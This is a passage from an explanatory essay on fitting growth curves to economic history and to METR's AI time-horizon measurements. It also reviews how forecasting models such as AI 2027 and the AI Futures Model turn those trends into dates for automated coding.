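An example with invented numbers shows how this creates an end date. Suppose an economy grows by 0.1% a year while its size is about 1, and by 2% a year from the time its size reaches about 100. A curve through these two points has a *B* of log 20 / log 100, or 0.65. The curve goes to infinity 1 / (0.65 × 0.02), or 77 years, after the second point, even though the economy's growth stays at 2%. A positive *B* is therefore evidence that growth has risen at some point, but not that it will rise again.

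To separate the two histories, Garfinkel fitted the equation only to data from before the industrial revolution. For population up to 1700, the estimate of *B* was not significantly above zero, with a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to the longer intervals made it significant, but mainly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE when farming began. He also looked at studies that estimate regional populations by counting dated archaeological remains, such as charcoal and bones. Many show a burst of growth around the start of intensive farming and then a flat or falling population, which looks more like a step than a smooth acceleration. He thought there was about a one in three chance that these studies were practically uninformative.

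Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the hyperbola in the discussion of Garfinkel's work. He pointed out that a model with three separate exponential periods has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The dates of the supposed steps between periods also differ by region, and someone who picks each date after looking at the graph will usually find a step, as the disputes over long-wave turning points showed.

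Christiano also offered a simple check on whether growth had accelerated. If population grew fivefold from the year 1 to 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. In the standard figures, it rose about 42-fold over that earlier period, from 4 million to 170 million. Growth must have sped up at some point before 1700 unless the figures are badly wrong, and Christiano conceded that they might be. If the population in the year 1 was larger than people think, growth after that date was slower and the gap mostly disappears. The case for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions thus depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of population in the year 1.

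Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any *B* above zero leads to a singularity. He also said that the hypothesis did not specify a model of chance, so nobody could calculate how surprising the data were. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. Roodman also answered the complaint that Kremer's theory ignores institutions and culture. He said that economists count anything that raises output from given inputs as technology, and that larger populations may try out more institutions too.

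However, Roodman's own results partly favour Garfinkel on the central point. Roodman asked whether the industrial revolution could be random variation around a smooth trend, and within his model it could not. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820.

The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above 50%, though this depends on the assumptions. Christiano takes the record as a reason to say "maybe, maybe not" to a coming acceleration rather than to rule it out. Two jumps about ten thousand years apart are too few to establish an interval, so a history of jumps can't date the next one. Only the smooth hyperbola gives a date, and the evidence for it is weakest in the centuries that would distinguish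 it from a jump.

### Whether AI could restart the loop

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, combined the theory with the fall in birth rates in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. He argued that growth sped up in the past because extra output increased all the inputs that matter, including people. When richer families began to have fewer children, extra output stopped producing extra people and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again produce more workers, in the form of computers, and growth could accelerate. Davidson thought this plausible within the century but far from certain. Alexander had similarly argued in *1960* (2019) that slower population growth prevented the singularity von Foerster predicted, and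 that AI might make it possible again by letting people turn money into researchers.

In Roodman's equations, each input has an exponent that measures how strongly it affects output. Growth accelerates if the exponents of all the inputs that grow when output grows add up to more than 1, and settles at a steady rate if they add up to less than 1. His illustrative values are 0.3 each for capital, population and education, and 1 for technology, but technology counts for only 0.67 in the total because he assumes that each discovery makes the next one harder.

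| Inputs that grow with output | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital, population and education | 1.57 | growth accelerates |
| Technology, capital and education | 1.27–1.29 | growth accelerates |
| Technology and capital | 0.97 | steady growth |
| Technology and capital, with machines doing all human work | 1.57 | growth accelerates |

The range in the second row depends on how technology affects education. With these values, the fall in birth rates alone does not stop the acceleration, and education must also stop responding to output. The value in the third row is so close to 1 that a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result.

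The outcome depends most on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Roodman adapted the estimates of Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research has become much less productive since 1930. On those figures, technology counts for 0.25 instead of 0.67. If machines did all human work, the total would be 1.15, still enough for acceleration. But machines would have to take over about three-quarters of labour's contribution to push the total above 1, compared with about 6% if technology counts for 0.67.

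These calculations also assume that plentiful capital can make up for scarce labour. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks would limit total output, however many machines the economy had. Von Foerster's equation did not allow for families wanting fewer children, and a model in which machines replace all labour may leave out something equally important.

Davidson argues that growth would accelerate if AI could do most human work, but this argument alone does not give a date. World output before that point contains little information about its timing, so forecasters who want a date have to look at measurements of AI itself.

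## Curves fitted to measurements of AI capability

Forecasters extrapolate the time horizon more than any other measure of AI. It is usually defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR works out one number for each AI model and then fits a line through the numbers:

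1. It collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.
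3. Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

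In the fourth step, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1. It then has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. With a *β* of 0.5 the curve is flatter, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes.

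The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

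### Doubling times from seven months to under four

In a March 2025 paper, METR reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons over time accounted for 98% of their variation. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that the long-run slope mattered more than the horizon of any particular model.

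Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. METR's first report noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but it had only six data points for that period (*METR Time Horizons*). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, about 185 in 2024 and about 135 in 2025. A re-analysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gave 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

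METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The horizon of a single model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. By the central estimates, the horizon doubled in about two months, but if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were at the low end of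 its interval, it would be only slightly above the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

Errors of this size change the trend little because it covers such a large range. METR's author doesn't know whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was half a second or three seconds. Going from either figure to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 takes 14 to 16 doublings in seven years, or one every five to six months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only six hours, the doubling time would rise by half a month at most.

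*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more carefully by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Four shapes for the same points

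The slope is an average over the past, and a forecast also requires choosing the shape of the curve. In 2025 METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It did not use an S-shaped logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a tiny change in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

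Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a student who got the hard questions isn't penalised. Here, AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random part, because two tasks that take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an AI. Moss then modelled the growth of ability over time with four different curves and calculated when the 50% horizon would reach 125 years, a threshold that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

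| Growth of ability | Growth of the horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | superexponential | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | free to speed up or slow down | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | levels off | almost never reached | |

The four curves fit the existing data about equally well. Moss compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to choose between them. The left-out results came from the same period as the others, so the scores measure how well each curve fills gaps in the record. A forecaster needs a different out-of-sample test, of how well each curve predicts next year's models.

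Each interval in the table is calculated assuming its curve is correct, so the intervals are too narrow for anyone who doesn't know which shape is right. The average dates for exponential and quadratic growth are more than two and a half years apart. Moss adds that all the intervals should be even wider, because the analysis treats the human timings as exact.

The extrapolation also covers about as many doublings as the record. METR has observed 14 to 16 doublings since 2019, and going from 12 hours to 125 years takes another 14 to 16, depending on whether a year means about 2,000 working hours or every hour in the calendar year. No task in the suite that Moss used takes longer than 30 hours.

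Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like those that von Foerster and Roodman fitted to population and output. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and uses data to narrow it. Here the data hardly changed the range for the date at which the curve reaches infinity, so they contained almost no information about that date.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that Moss had left out the oldest models, and expected the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole range from 2019. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record, and the gaps between their scores narrowed. None of the smooth curves fitted well around mid-2024, when growth sped up.

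That bend raises the problem Garfinkel found with the industrial revolution, where a single step up in the growth rate can look like continuous acceleration in a regression. Estimates of the doubling time have shrunk from seven months to about four and then to 3.6, but most of that drop would appear even if the pace had changed only once. The estimates cover different, overlapping periods, and the seven-month figure averages in the slower years before 2024.

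### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR dismissed the S-curve too quickly. They fitted one to the 15 best models in METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had passed on 6 June 2025. The typical error in fitting the models' time horizons was 5 minutes for their S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

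Ge and colleagues' comparison favours the S-curve because of how they measured errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of 10% counts the same for an early model as for a late one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a miss of five minutes counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for GPT-5. As a result, the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

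Their second model has more of an economic rationale. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, and each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted curves, the base model's growth started to slow in November 2024 and growth in reasoning was due to slow in June 2026. Successive S-curves can look like one exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving, so on this view METR's trend will continue only if there are further breakthroughs. This is a reasonable warning, and similar to Schumpeter's picture of growth in waves of innovation, but the model doesn't predict when the breakthroughs will stop.

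The single S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Two weeks after the paper came out, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the estimate's interval is above that ceiling.

### METR's own list of errors

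In a March 2026 note, METR described weaknesses in its estimates, starting with an error it had just corrected. Its fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. This lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, making the whole trend slightly too steep. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

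The shape of the success curve matters more. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model is better than the real one. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

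The suite also had few tasks near the time horizons of recent models. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but a statistician who works with METR said that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest. The other lengths are estimates, and according to the March note, one in five estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably those whose lengths METR overestimated most, which would make the best models look better than they are. One correction for this lowered their horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

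A small number of tasks can therefore change a result. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of research-engineering problems that the model solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

METR's most general problem is saturation, meaning the best models pass so many tasks that the suite can no longer separate them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

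Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that longer tasks will fully solve the problem. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a person months usually consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents can split up such projects, a horizon of two weeks might let them do work of almost any length, and the measure would no longer be very informative.

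The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some without a clear right answer. The models did badly on the latter, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes work that a program can check. Work that depends on judgment may follow the same trend some years later, or a different one.

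### How many independent observations there are

METR's series has more independent observations than Kondratieff's two and a half waves, though fewer than the number of models suggests.

Of the 15 best models that Ge and colleagues used, five cover February 2019 to November 2023 and ten cover the 18 months from May 2024. OpenAI built eleven, Anthropic three and xAI one. Because consecutive models from one company have so much in common, the logarithm of the horizon may behave somewhat like a random walk with an upward drift, so several points in a row can lie above the long-run line by chance. As with English coal output, a researcher could simulate such random walks and count how often a bend as sharp as the one in 2024 appears when the drift stays constant.

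The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, shows why it matters which company's models are behind a trend, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The frontier of this index started rising about twice as fast in 2024. That speed-up came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed no change that year. In late 2025, Anthropic's scores began rising faster by a similar factor, and its models took over the frontier. Each company had only one speed-up, and the frontier is not rising four times as fast as it did before 2024. If Anthropic was late to adopt the same training technique, both speed-ups came from a single innovation and give no reason to expect another speed-up.

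All the models also take the same test, so if METR has misjudged the length of a task, the error affects every model that attempts it. This makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than the individual horizons, but adding more models doesn't remove the error.

### Whether the measure was built with the trend in view

Modis and Kleinknecht worked with lists of events that someone had selected knowing how history turned out. METR's method is much less exposed to hindsight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses release dates only to place the points on the chart, not to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't produce the growth in horizons.

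The tasks are less independent of the trend. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection, according to its notes on limitations. As models improve, METR has to add longer tasks, and it more often has to guess their lengths. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that if it has consistently overestimated them, some of the acceleration since 2025 is measurement error. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short, and that this could change the doubling time. Outsiders can't test this without METR's data.

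Human time may also be an uneven measure of task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that it does over most of the range, but that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

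GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and GPT-5 had one of more than two hours in 2025, so the models in between crossed the flat stretch. Some of the rapid growth in those years was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. Growth since then has been in a range where the ruler appears steady, so the flat stretch can't explain why the fast pace continued. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

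### Whether a break was dated after seeing the data

Christiano's simulations of American output showed that a researcher who looks for the sharpest bend in a series can easily find a statistically significant one. The same problem came up in the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, where one writer proposed testing the 2024 speed-up by checking whether a line with a bend fits better than a straight one. Another replied that it always will, because the bend is an extra parameter that the researcher can place wherever it reduces the error.

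Later data have removed much of this objection for time horizons. METR suggested the faster pace in March 2025, based on six models. Models released since then, whose results nobody had seen at the time, have matched or exceeded that pace. Long-wave researchers have never been able to test a turning point so quickly.

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is much more recent. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code.

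*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which METR published on 24 November, fits the record with a line that bends once, in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and by 14% a year later. At the later rate, six or seven months bring as much improvement as 2022 to early 2026 did.

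METR chose where to put the bend after seeing all the data, so the ordinary significance tests would be too lenient. But chance would rarely produce a sevenfold change of slope in a series that had been falling so steadily. It is harder to tell whether the new rate will last.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the bend matches what people outside OpenAI already knew. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account the steep stretch is a company catching up with where it would have been anyway. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht made a similar argument about the boom of the 1920s, which they treated as reconstruction after the war, and a forecaster who extended either period would be extrapolating a recovery.

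This explanation has an advantage over most explanations of breaks because it relies on a statement Brockman made months before OpenAI published the data. It is still only one possible explanation. It accounts for the date of the bend better than for its size, and delays at OpenAI can't explain any speed-up at other companies. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the loss of Anthropic's models as well, so researchers can now compare records from two companies, though that is still a small number.

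Trends in measures of AI capability also break at different times, much as Gallegati's output and price waves did. Time horizons began growing faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. When the loss began falling faster in 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar measure called MCI showed no break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text while working on a problem.

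Part of the mismatch is expected. Kaplan notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the time horizon reflects both stages. A break in the loss is therefore weak evidence of a break in what AI systems can do, just as a wave in prices is weak evidence of a wave in output.

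### How the AI series compare with the long-wave series

| Series | Period | Data | Repetitions so far | Wait for the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wholesale prices | 1780s–1920s | over 100 annual values | 2.5 waves | decades |
| World output growth, Korotayev and Tsirel | 1871–2007 | 137 annual values, partly reconstructed | 2.6 waves | decades |
| METR time horizons | 2019 to February 2026 | 15 frontier models by November 2025, more since | 14–16 doublings | months |
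| OpenAI pretraining loss | 2022–2026 | 13 models | one change of pace | months |

METR's series is the strongest of these. Growth could have stopped or slowed sharply at each doubling, and over seven years it did neither. The claim of steady growth has therefore passed many more tests than the claim of a fifty-year cycle. The pretraining record is closer to the evidence Kondratieff had, because a forecaster who relies on the new pace has seen it only once, for less than a year.

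METR also measures ability directly, by giving a model a task and counting the passes, whereas Roodman had to assume the income of people who left no records. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it ran 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks and got results that mostly lay within the old margins of error. Some of the others were no longer available, so METR is gradually losing the ability to retest its earlier results, which nobody has for the economy of 1873.

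The trend also appears without detrending or a moving average, so it can't come from the processing that created Kuznets's long swings. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the length of the time horizons varies greatly. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. This agreement is useful evidence that the growth doesn't come from one set of tasks, but the same models produced the results in every field, so the results aren't independent.

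These advantages help in estimating the average pace of progress much more than the shape of the curve, and the shape largely determines the date of a distant threshold. The frequent data should eventually help with the shape too. The horizon reaches one month in September 2028 under Moss's exponential curve and in November 2027 under the quadratic one. Evidence favouring one of them could therefore arrive within about two years, if METR can build tasks long enough to measure the horizon.

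## Models that turn AI trends into dates

Moss's curves fitted METR's measurements about equally well but gave dates more than two years apart, so anyone who wants a date has to choose a curve for reasons other than fit. Forecasters have made this choice in building simulations, which also include estimates of how much AI will speed up its own development.

### The arithmetic of a date

A forecast of this kind needs a starting level, a doubling time, a target and an assumption about whether the doublings get shorter. Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of one working week and the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster believes AI can take over a certain job once the horizon reaches 1,024 weeks, or about 20 years of full-time work. Getting from 1 to 1,024 weeks takes ten doublings, which is 40 months if the doubling time stays constant.

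Now suppose each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If the first takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

months. When *r* is less than 1, this total never exceeds *T* / (1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *r* is 0.9 and the limit is 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. At that point the horizon is infinite.

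| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 50 months | never |
| same length | 40 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 32 months | after 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 26 months | after 40 months |

A horizon whose doubling time shrinks in this way grows hyperbolically, like the population curve that reaches infinity in November 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the growth rate rises with the horizon to the power 0.15. The corresponding exponent in Roodman's fit to world output is 0.55.

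The date at which the projected task length becomes infinite depends only on *T*, the length of the first doubling, and *r*, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, that date is 40 months away. It stays the same whether today's best model can do tasks of a second or a week, and whether the target is a month or a century.

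The shrinkage is hard to detect in early data. Three doublings take 12 months at a constant pace and 10.8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a difference of five weeks. If METR misjudged a model's horizon by a factor of two, the error would equal four months of progress at the constant pace. A forecaster therefore has to assume a value for *r* long before it can be estimated from the measurements.

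### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. An appendix, *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

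The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. They set it at 15 minutes and estimated that it doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They gave 45% of the weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, about as much to a constant doubling time, and the rest to doubling times that lengthen.

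Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it needed ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those targets are about 10 and 16 doublings from a 15-minute horizon. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, Jurkovic's target is 45 months away and Lifland's is 73. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, they are 29 and 37 months away, which cuts the gap from more than two years to eight months.

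The simulation then shortened all these times, assuming that AI would speed up research along the way. In Lifland's version, AI made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. So even the "exponential" curve accelerated in calendar time.

The forecasters preferred a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. They estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and then how long it would take to get from there to real engineering work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a third set of estimates. Each forecaster adjusted the result for anything the model left out, such as government intervention or trouble at a leading company.

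| Median year for a superhuman coder | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

The intervals around the model's dates were much wider than the differences between the medians. The 80% intervals for Lifland and FutureSearch ended after 2050.

### titotal's critique and the forecasters' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. It mainly argued that the forecasters had given weak reasons for the shrinking-doubling curve, most of which did not favour it over other accelerating curves. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% shrinkage and the 15-minute starting horizon at single values, while sampling other inputs from a range. When a reader changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still put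 the most likely arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The model also matched the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards with median inputs, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements. The modelled speed of research was 1.1 in 2025 but about 0.6 in 2022. A value below 1 would mean that AI assistance had slowed research down, whereas Jurkovic had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

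A third complaint was that the model was too complex for the data. The full calculation had at least nine adjustable parameters, while METR had 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to those points, each with three parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters accepted that many curves fit the data and that they had not developed their thinking on acceleration enough. They traced the odd speeds for 2022 to a mistake in their code. The program calculated the speed-up halfway to the superhuman coder as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains over unassisted research, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. Correcting this made the median about nine months later.

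The correction and other fixes, several prompted by a second critic, moved the median of the time-horizon method under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected superexponential curve matched past horizons much better. The forecasters admitted this was luck, because they had not checked the model against past data before publishing it.

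They defended the acceleration itself with two arguments. The first is that the horizon is defined by how long tasks take people, so an AI better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

This argument is sound if its premises hold, but it doesn't establish when doubling times start to shrink or by how much. They could stay constant until shortly before the trend reaches infinity. The forecasters thought such an abrupt change was unlikely, but offered only their best guess.

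Their second argument is that later doublings should be easier because they depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubted this because training data contain many more examples of short tasks than of long ones, and a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience.

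Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, and the best models reached about a week in late 2026. METR's next measurements could therefore provide some evidence on the value of *r*.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The same group replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It still assumes that each doubling takes less than the one before, with a median reduction of 8%, but it measures the doublings in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The new target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

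The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August the forecasters stopped relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about how much the doubling times shrink.

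They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, so the gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

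| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | 5.0 | September 2028 |

All the alternative values come from the same update. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's estimates. Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its own figures were too low. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The target matters least of the three inputs here, which is an improvement on the time-horizon method.

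The doubling time has a weaker basis than the table suggests. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in one round and 4 about seven months later, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. But the first figure is the median among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the two are a poor basis for a trend. Both also rely on engineers' opinions of their own speed. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

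The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI developer, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the methods are not independent, because the same people supplied the inputs, all three share one forecast of computing power, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own values for uplift.

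The largest revision came on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and his colleagues converted this to a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

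All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The new date came from the old model, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Kokotajlo's version discarded at least 96% of the futures. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027. Requiring them to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

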